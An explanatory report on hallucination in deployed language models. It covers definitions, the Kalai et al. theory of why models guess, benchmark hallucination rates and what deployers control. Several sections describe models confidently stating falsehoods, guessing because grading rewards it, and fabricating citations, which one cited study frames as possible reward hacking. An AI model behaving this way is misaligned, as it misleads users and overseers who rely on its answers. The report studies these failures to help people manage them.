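# Hallucination in deployed language models: why prompting alone does not control it and what a risk manager can do

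## What is a hallucination, and which parts of a deployed system can its operator change?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models, and many organisations now use them to answer customers or summarise documents for staff. Sometimes the text they produce reads well but is false, which researchers call hallucination.

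Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

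Three tries at one question are too few to show how often this happens, and DeepSeek-V3 is an old model. But the question wasn't a trick, and the model output a date in exactly the requested format even though the instruction was to give one only if it had one. The prompt didn't specify what to output otherwise, which is a weakness.

### Two kinds of hallucination

For an organisation that deploys a language model, a workable definition of a hallucination is a plausible statement by the model that is false or that its supplied source does not support.

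The birthday DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai is false. Nobody gave the model a document to consult, so its answer is checked against Kalai's actual date of birth. Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) call this a factuality error.

A faithfulness error is a mismatch between a model's output and the material it was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion, below analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary states the revenue correctly but says the company exceeded expectations, an error that anyone can catch by checking the article.

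An answer can also be true but unfaithful. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a user who asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be correct but isn't in the reference text. This would not matter much in a literature quiz. But suppose an insurer's assistant answers from the insurer's own policy wording and adds a detail that is true of most policies on the market. The detail may be false of this policy, and nobody can check it against the wording. This is why the definition counts unsupported statements as well as false ones.

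Researchers also describe hallucinations as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but the meaning of "extrinsic" varies. In work on summarisation, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds information the source does not contain and so can be true. Kalai and colleagues instead use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality.

### Why researchers dispute the word and the definition

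In psychiatry a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection that a model is indifferent to truth, so it makes no sense to describe its errors as misperception. Some researchers prefer "fabrication", and others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that fill a gap in memory with no intent to deceive. But the meaning of "confabulation" varies between papers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, as the three birthdays did, while Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for errors that no rewording of the question corrects.

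The disagreement over the definition matters more in practice. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who studies general question answering would not, because it is true.

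They propose specifying three things before anyone counts errors: the reference (what counts as true for this task), the view (which part of the reference the model can access) and the conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those choices. The conflict policy is a business decision for the deployer. A bank, for example, might decide that its current fee schedule overrides anything the model learned in training.

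Two boundary cases remain open. The first is a claim that can't be verified. Liu and colleagues label claims true, false or unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts everything unverifiable as hallucination, while conceding that many researchers disagree. The second is a hedged error, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July". Kim and colleagues would exclude it because the hedge, unlike a confident error, gives the reader a cue to check.

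They also found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 defined it as a confident or plausible error. In their survey of 24 first authors, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. It therefore makes sense to ask a vendor that advertises 40% fewer hallucinations what it counted as a hallucination.

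### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given an input, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and appends it to the text, and these steps repeat until the answer is complete.

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write this out in the standard form. Let x be the input and y the output, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ. Then

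P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the input and the tokens already written. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training. The input x consists of the deployer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the user's latest question.

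In the birthday example, suppose the day and the month are one token each. To use invented numbers, the model might give "03" a probability of 4% as the day and, after "03", give "07" a probability of 25% as the month. The answer 03-07 then has a probability of 1%. No step in this calculation looks up Kalai's date of birth. The model tends to produce the right date if the training data made that date likely.

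Picking tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, is called sampling, and it explains how one question could yield three dates. Sampling can also produce a false answer when the true one is the most probable. Suppose the right birthday has a probability of 5% and the 364 wrong ones share the remaining 95%, with none of them above 1%. The right date is then the most likely single answer, but the model still outputs a wrong date 19 times out of 20. Anh-Hoang and colleagues give a common description of hallucination that is too narrow to include this case, since they write that it occurs when the model gives a false output a higher probability than the true one.

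Two settings adjust the sampling. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and top_p excludes the least likely tokens. At the lowest temperature the software takes the most likely token each time, so the answer hardly varies. This consistency does not make the answer more accurate. The model may return the same wrong date every time, without the variation between answers that might have warned somebody. Kim and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings of Meta's open Llama models mostly changed the wording. Across settings, the answers matched word for word only 34% of the time, while the researchers' classification of them agreed 85% of the time.

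### Who controls each part

Three parties share control of a deployed system. The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into a product or process, and the user types the question. Kalai and colleagues ran the birthday test in DeepSeek's own app, so DeepSeek was both developer and deployer, and the researchers, as users, controlled only the message.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
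|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Determine the probability of each token | Developer; the deployer chooses which model to use |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before every user message | Deployer |
| User message | Asks the question | User |
| Retrieved documents | Put source material into the input | Deployer, for its own collection; often the developer, for built-in search |
| Sampling settings | Govern how the software picks tokens | Developer on some new models, otherwise the deployer |
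| Tools | Let the model search, calculate or act | Deployer, within limits that the developer sets |
| Output checks | Test the answer before anyone sees it | Deployer |
| Human reader | Accepts, corrects or rejects the answer | Deployer if the reader is on its staff, otherwise the user |

A deployer that rents a model over the internet can choose the model but can't keep it unchanged. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 7 October and again on 24 November, though OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on 30 September that Anthropic would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, so a deployer that had tested its product on that model had two months to switch. Organisations that run an open model on their own machines can keep it unchanged or train it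 further, but they have to maintain it themselves.

The deployer controls the system prompt, and it is the easiest part to change, which is probably why so many attempts to control hallucination start there. But the developer's software still processes the prompt, and the developer can change that software. For example, with GPT-6.2 in November 2026, OpenAI changed how its interface handles the field for top-level instructions. So a prompt that worked before an upgrade needs to be tested again afterward.

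The deployer has little control over user messages. A form or a menu can narrow what people ask, but it makes the product somewhat less useful. With an open text box, users will ask questions that nobody planned for.

Retrieved documents usually reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The purpose is grounding, which means tying an answer to supplied material so that a reader can check each claim against it. Deployers who use their own collection decide what it contains and how current it is. By contrast, the built-in search in OpenAI's healthcare configurations, released on 24 November, uses a dedicated index of medical sources, so a hospital that uses it relies on OpenAI's choice of sources.

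Deployers have been losing control over sampling. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top_p. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject requests that set these parameters, though the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. Much advice on hallucination begins with "set the temperature to zero", which deployers can no longer do on models like these.

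The deployer decides which tools to connect but has less control over whether the model uses them. Since 20 October, an organisation's administrators have been able to switch off Claude's web fetching or restrict it to approved sites. A deployer can give Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and ask it in the prompt to search, but a request that tries to force a tool call returns an error. If every answer must rest on a lookup, it is safer to run the search in the deployer's own code and put the results in the model's input.

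The last two parts, output checks and the human reader, operate after the model has produced an answer. Output checks are ordinary software or a second model, and the deployer can make them as strict as it likes. Who the reader is depends on the product. An employee reviewer works under the deployer's procedures and in principle has the time and training to check drafts. A customer reading a chatbot's reply has neither the time nor the training, and often doesn't know that the reply needs checking.

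### Abstention and calibration

The birthday prompt allowed a better response than a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, sorts responses to questions with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". It is not a hallucination because it contains no claim about the question.

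It is easy to build a system that never hallucinates if it can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a database of fixed questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Few organisations would pay for a system that answers so few questions. A useful system abstains when its answer would probably be wrong and answers otherwise, so it needs some signal of how likely the answer is to be right.

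Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other forecasts. Likewise, a model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct.

Calibration is different from accuracy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A calibrated model still makes errors. About 300 of every thousand answers it gives at 70% confidence will be wrong. But the deployer can act on the confidence levels, for instance by withholding answers that fall below a chosen one.

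A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, but can also worsen its calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards preferred answers. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these measurements show that post-training can have this effect but don't establish whether it does in current models.

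Deployers may not be able to see the model's probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't report them. To check whether such a model is calibrated, a deployer has to give it questions with known answers, ask for its confidence in each answer, and count how often the answers at each confidence level are right.

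## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

In November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund supposedly listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them searched the web or declined to answer, and all three were wrong. One real PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

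Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this example to introduce a two-part explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), a revision of the preprint that contained the birthday test. First, a base model learns to predict text during pretraining, and some false statements are a statistical by-product of doing that well. Second, post-training removes many of these errors but leaves others, partly because developers grade their models in a way that rewards guessing.

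The confident tone probably comes from the training text, which a base model imitates. People who write down a birthday usually know it. An obituary, for example, gives the date without a hedge, so a model that has learned from obituaries states an invented date the same way.

### Why prediction produces falsehoods even from perfect data

Kalai and colleagues ask whether a base model would still produce errors if every training text were true. To answer this, they compare writing with an easier task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program labels a statement valid or false. Half of the test statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are false and picked at random.

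Any language model can serve as such a labeller. The tester looks up the probability that the model assigns to a statement and labels it valid if the probability is above a cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly at this labelling must also produce errors when it writes:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is the set of plausible false statements and V the set of plausible valid ones, which includes "I don't know". |E| and |V| are the numbers of statements in each.
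- err is the probability that a statement the model generates belongs to E.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test statements that the labeller gets wrong when the cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Take all statements to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of such statements and the share of the training text that does.

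Suppose there are 1,000 people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. Leaving abstentions aside, V contains 1,000 true statements and E contains 364,000 false ones. The model has learned the form of a birthday statement but has no information about which dates are correct, so it spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 statements. Each gets 1/365,000, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the labeller marks them all false. It is wrong only about the true statements, which make up half of the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. No statement lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

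The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. A false statement above the cut-off makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only half of 1/|E| of the labelling test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ. This is the source of the factor of two.

Below the cut-off, the labeller's mistakes are true statements that it rejects. If δ is small, the model produces low-probability statements about as often as they appear in the training text. At most |V| true statements fall below the cut-off, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be false.

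The inequality is informative only if δ is small. Suppose 40% of the training text lies above the cut-off but only 30% of the model's output does. Raising the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off by one common factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would make the model better at predicting its training text. Pretraining makes improvements of this kind. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts) along that adjustment, so δ is close to zero when no easy improvement remains.

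A model can have this weak form of calibration while lacking every relevant fact, as the model in the example does. But models that never err don't have it. A model that outputs only "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. Both predict ordinary text badly and have a large δ, so pretraining leads away from them.

### Facts that appear only once

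A model that has read enough text rarely makes spelling mistakes, because spelling follows rules. No rule determines a person's birthday, so seeing a million birthdays doesn't help the model predict another. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues use the inequality to make a prediction based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

If a training set has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people who each come up only once, the singleton rate is 20%. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model trained on this set should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

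A model can memorise a date from a single mention, so the errors need not fall on the 20 million people who come up once. The number of such people matters because it indicates how many birthdays are missing from the data altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird will be of a new species is also about a fifth.

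When a person's birthday is missing from the training data, nothing the model has learned depends on the true date. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can therefore treat each missing date as if it were drawn at random after training. A model that names a date then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The exact result has correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

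err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and 364 is the number of wrong dates per person. For 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the corrections take off about two percentage points, which leaves a minimum of 18%. For one million examples they take off more than 12 points, and the minimum is below 8%. So "at least 20%" is a fair summary only when the data are very large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen and guesses the others. With 100 million examples its error rate would be at most 20.1%, so there is little room to raise the minimum.

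The prediction fits some familiar observations. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings are full of details that appear only once. Much of what customers ask a business, such as the opening hours of one branch or the terms of a discontinued tariff, probably appears rarely too. Kalai and colleagues report that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

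Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not stop a model from stating falsehoods with confidence. A calibrated base model abstains on a question about as often as the people who wrote its training text did. But those people abstained when they lacked the answer, and the answers they lacked are largely unrelated to the ones the model lacks.

The theorem also assumes, for simplicity, that there is only one way to write each fact and that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The restriction to calibrated models matters more to a deployer, because post-training can increase δ, as OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 suggest, and almost every product uses a post-trained model. The 20% therefore describes the model before post-training, and nobody can derive a deployed assistant's hallucination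 rate from it.

### Errors that have other causes

Some facts follow a rule that the model is badly built to apply. The preprint's second question, similar in style to the birthday one, is how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The right answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and two other assistants gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The model makes this mistake because it receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters, not because it lacks data. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out.

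Trigram models, the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s, illustrate the same point more starkly. They predicted each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", which would be the same if the sentence began with "He". It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

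References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work, so a typical title appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, and the singleton rate ought to be low. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that their theorem sets a minimum error rate but no maximum, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it means that a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because any errors above the predicted minimum can be attributed to a poor model.

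Finally, training data contain many falsehoods, and base models reproduce them. The preprint mentions this problem as "garbage in, garbage out" but does not analyse it formally. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A developer can recognise a popular myth and train against it, but doing the same for millions of unremarkable dates is much harder.

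### Why guessing survives later training

A developer could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score models' answers explains why they have only partly done this.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. On 3,650 questions about birthdays that the model has no information on, a model that always guesses would average 10 right answers and 3,640 false ones. It would still rank above a model that always abstains and says nothing false.

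Penalizing wrong answers changes this. If each wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above a confidence threshold of 50%. A larger penalty raises the threshold. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the question itself, and they tried this on four models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined how common right-or-wrong grading was in the ten tests behind four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without that option. In SWE-bench, a model has to repair real software, and a faulty repair gets the same score as an admission of failure.

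The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues point out that a reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one that contains a hallucination.

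Ten tests are a small sample, and leaderboards have changed since June 2025. Stanford's HELM project also has tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer, but they were not on the HELM leaderboard that the survey covered. Some scoring has also changed. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

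They also measured how caution affects results under ordinary grading by having GPT-5 answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain whenever its two answers disagreed. By their scoring, wrong answers fell from about 44% of the total to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. For most deployers, the reduction in errors would be worth the lost right answers. But on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the more careful version scores seven points lower. Three other leading models showed the same pattern, and the preprint's plain-language companion describes an older OpenAI model that slightly outscored a newer one while making far more errors.

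Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue instead that developers choose data, methods and versions according to leaderboard scores, so models increasingly favour guessing. This is believable, but they have not measured how much of the hallucination in current models arises this way.

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with that second model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that these people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, the training directly rewards a confident tone, and a penalty on a public leaderboard would not remove that reward.

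Three of the *Nature* article's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and the article attributes much of the problem to leaderboards that no single company controls. But a developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training whatever the leaderboards reward.

### An attempt to separate ignorance from incentive

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, the model's lack of the fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but don't separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them using invented citations.

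The main study used twelve versions of open models, covering the base model and three successive stages of post-training in each of three families. Its 900 questions were split equally among well-known works, obscure but real works, and works that don't exist. A model can rarely recall an obscure work and can never recall a nonexistent one, so if ignorance alone explained fabrication, the model should behave similarly on these two groups. Before running any model, Naboulsi registered a prediction that if rewards were driving fabrication, fabrication about obscure works would rise most steeply with post-training.

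The registered prediction failed because fabrication rose about as fast on the well-known works as on the obscure ones. On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or unsupported citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training.

The rise is ambiguous because the base models hardly cited anything. OLMo-2, for example, gave a citation in 5% of its answers before post-training and 76% after. A model that gives no citations can't invent one, so the low starting figure doesn't show that base models cite accurately. Post-training teaches a model to do what users ask, and users in this study asked for sources.

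Another result points the same way. With the weights held fixed, asking the post-trained models for at least two citations raised fabrication from 34% to 74%. A separate control showed that asking for a longer answer did not account for all of the increase. Naboulsi thinks either learned rewards or plain instruction-following could cause this, and answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changes too. The models were also small compared with those that most deployers rent in late 2026.

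The study does show how careless grading could go wrong. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

### What researchers found inside a model

Other researchers have looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers identified "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then strengthened or suppressed them to see how the model's answers changed.

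The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default. A group of connected features, active unless something else suppressed it, led the model to reply that it had too little information. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature associated with known entities suppressed this group, and the model answered. The group stayed active when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model, and the model declined.

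The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model replied quite consistently that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they produced a hallucination by changing the mechanism they thought was responsible.

Anthropic reports that the same failure can occur without any intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, and the model produces something plausible. In these cases the model answers because the subject is familiar, even though it lacks the particular fact.

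That would make half-familiar subjects riskier than unknown ones. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. A regional insurer or a mid-sized software company may well be a half-familiar subject, with a name that appears often enough in the training text to be familiar and products that hardly appear. These studies did not test that case, so a deployer should test it with questions about its own products.

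Anthropic states that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the method shows may be an artefact of the tools. The examples come from one older model. The experiments show that this mechanism can cause a hallucination, but not what share of hallucinations it causes.

It is less clear whether models represent their own uncertainty more generally. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites earlier findings that a model's internal activity and its answers about how sure it is both help predict whether it is right. In a later study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and asked the model about its internal state. In some scenarios, the model detected the insertion and named the concept. Detecting an inserted concept is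 a different task from detecting that a birthday is missing, so this is at best indirect evidence that models represent their own uncertainty.

If models contain a usable signal of their own uncertainty, some hallucinations could have been prevented with information the model already had. That would fit the argument about incentives, since training that never rewards a model for declining to answer does little to teach it to use the signal.

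### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination, and others have repeated the claim. Gumaan (2025) summarises the reasoning in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The truth is defined as a function that assigns the correct output to every input. No computable model can match every such function on every input, even if the functions are computable. So a model that has to handle open-ended questions will get some of them wrong.

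Results like this usually rest on a diagonal argument. The models are numbered, and so are the questions. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. The argument is valid, but because the correct answers are chosen to make each model wrong, it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about insurance policies or drug doses.

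Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is the system that answers from a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Gumaan writes that a failure becomes a hallucination when the model "still produces an answer", so a model could avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Both sides can agree that every model lacks some answers, but they differ over whether it has to answer those questions anyway.

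The birthday example shows how a model can avoid the theorem's minimum error rate by abstaining. The calibrated model memorises every date it has seen and guesses the rest. If it always abstained on the rest instead, its error rate would drop from about 20% to zero. Its δ would rise from zero to about 20%, because abstentions would be far more common in its output than in the training text, and the inequality would no longer impose a minimum.

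Kalai and colleagues write that a well-aligned model should be "poorly calibrated", but they mean only that its output no longer mirrors the training text. Its stated confidence can still match its accuracy.

Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. The trade-off is that some questions go unanswered. The model in the example has to decline a fifth of the questions, and it can pick the right fifth only because it has a perfect record of which dates it has seen, which real models lack. The preprint also cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who found a related trade-off. For a broad class of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range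 of valid ones.

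## How often do current models hallucinate, and how much does the choice of model matter?

A model that abstains more makes fewer errors but also answers fewer questions, so no single percentage describes how often it hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%.

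These results give three different error rates, depending on which questions go into the denominator.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | What the rate is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% | Estimating how many false answers a product will give |
| Questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% | Deciding whether a reader can rely on an answer |
| Questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% | Judging what the model does when it lacks the answer |

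The first rate matters for planning. If customers asked 10,000 questions like these each month, a deployer could expect 2,600 false answers from GPT-5-thinking-mini and 7,500 from o4-mini.

The second measure, the share of given answers that are false, matters to someone deciding whether to act on an answer the model has given. By this measure, the newer model is only moderately better. It abstains far more often, but more than half of the answers it gives are false.

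The third rate is useful when a deployer has somewhere else to send a question, such as a search tool or a member of staff. Software can forward the question when the model abstains, but a confident false answer would not trigger this.

A vendor can choose the denominator most favorable to its model. Switching from o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini cuts hallucinations by about two-thirds on the first and third measures, but by less than 30% on the second. The first rate equals the third multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right (for GPT-5-thinking-mini, 33% of 78% is 26%). So a model that knows the answer to nearly every question can make few errors overall even if it almost always guesses when it doesn't know.

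### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

Both SimpleQA results are from 2025 and from small models. For current models, the most useful comparison is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones.

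In one question, the tested model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A second language model grades the reply and would mark 24.8 correct, 25 partially correct and 28.0 incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

The models get no documents or search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The published rates therefore show how often models guess after being told not to.

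Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. Jackson and colleagues define

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend. The hallucination rate uses the third denominator in the table above, which is the number of questions the model didn't get right. A press report that a model "hallucinates 50% of the time" on this test usually means that it gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, which can be a small share of all questions.

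A model that abstained on every question would score zero on the index. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so that model would have ranked fourth. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

### Where the current models stand

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the test, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had already published, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The index is now called the net score.

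On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, when it runs at its maximum reasoning effort (the setting for how much a model works through a question before answering). The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

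When the most accurate model on the leaderboard doesn't give the right answer, it gives a false one more than half the time. But only about one in eight of its answers is false, because it usually answers correctly.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so they were wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. But they also answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2 did. Each got at most about two-thirds right, because a higher share, with a 4% hallucination rate, would have put it above the third-highest net score, 64, and neither model is in the top three.

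The better model for a deployer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% right. On 1,000 such questions, it would give 600 right answers and 16 wrong ones, while Fable 5.2 would give about 790 and 120. Choosing Gemini would then lose 190 right answers and avoid 104 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. The ratio is far higher than that for a tool that gives pharmacists drug doses, but it may be lower for one that suggests quiz questions for an editor to check.

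No OpenAI model is in the top three for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate on the new version. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 51% figure is for an older model.

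A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, ranks third on the new board at 8%. On an earlier Artificial Analysis board, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A deployer choosing a model by its hallucination rate therefore needs to look at accuracy as well.

### Longer answers

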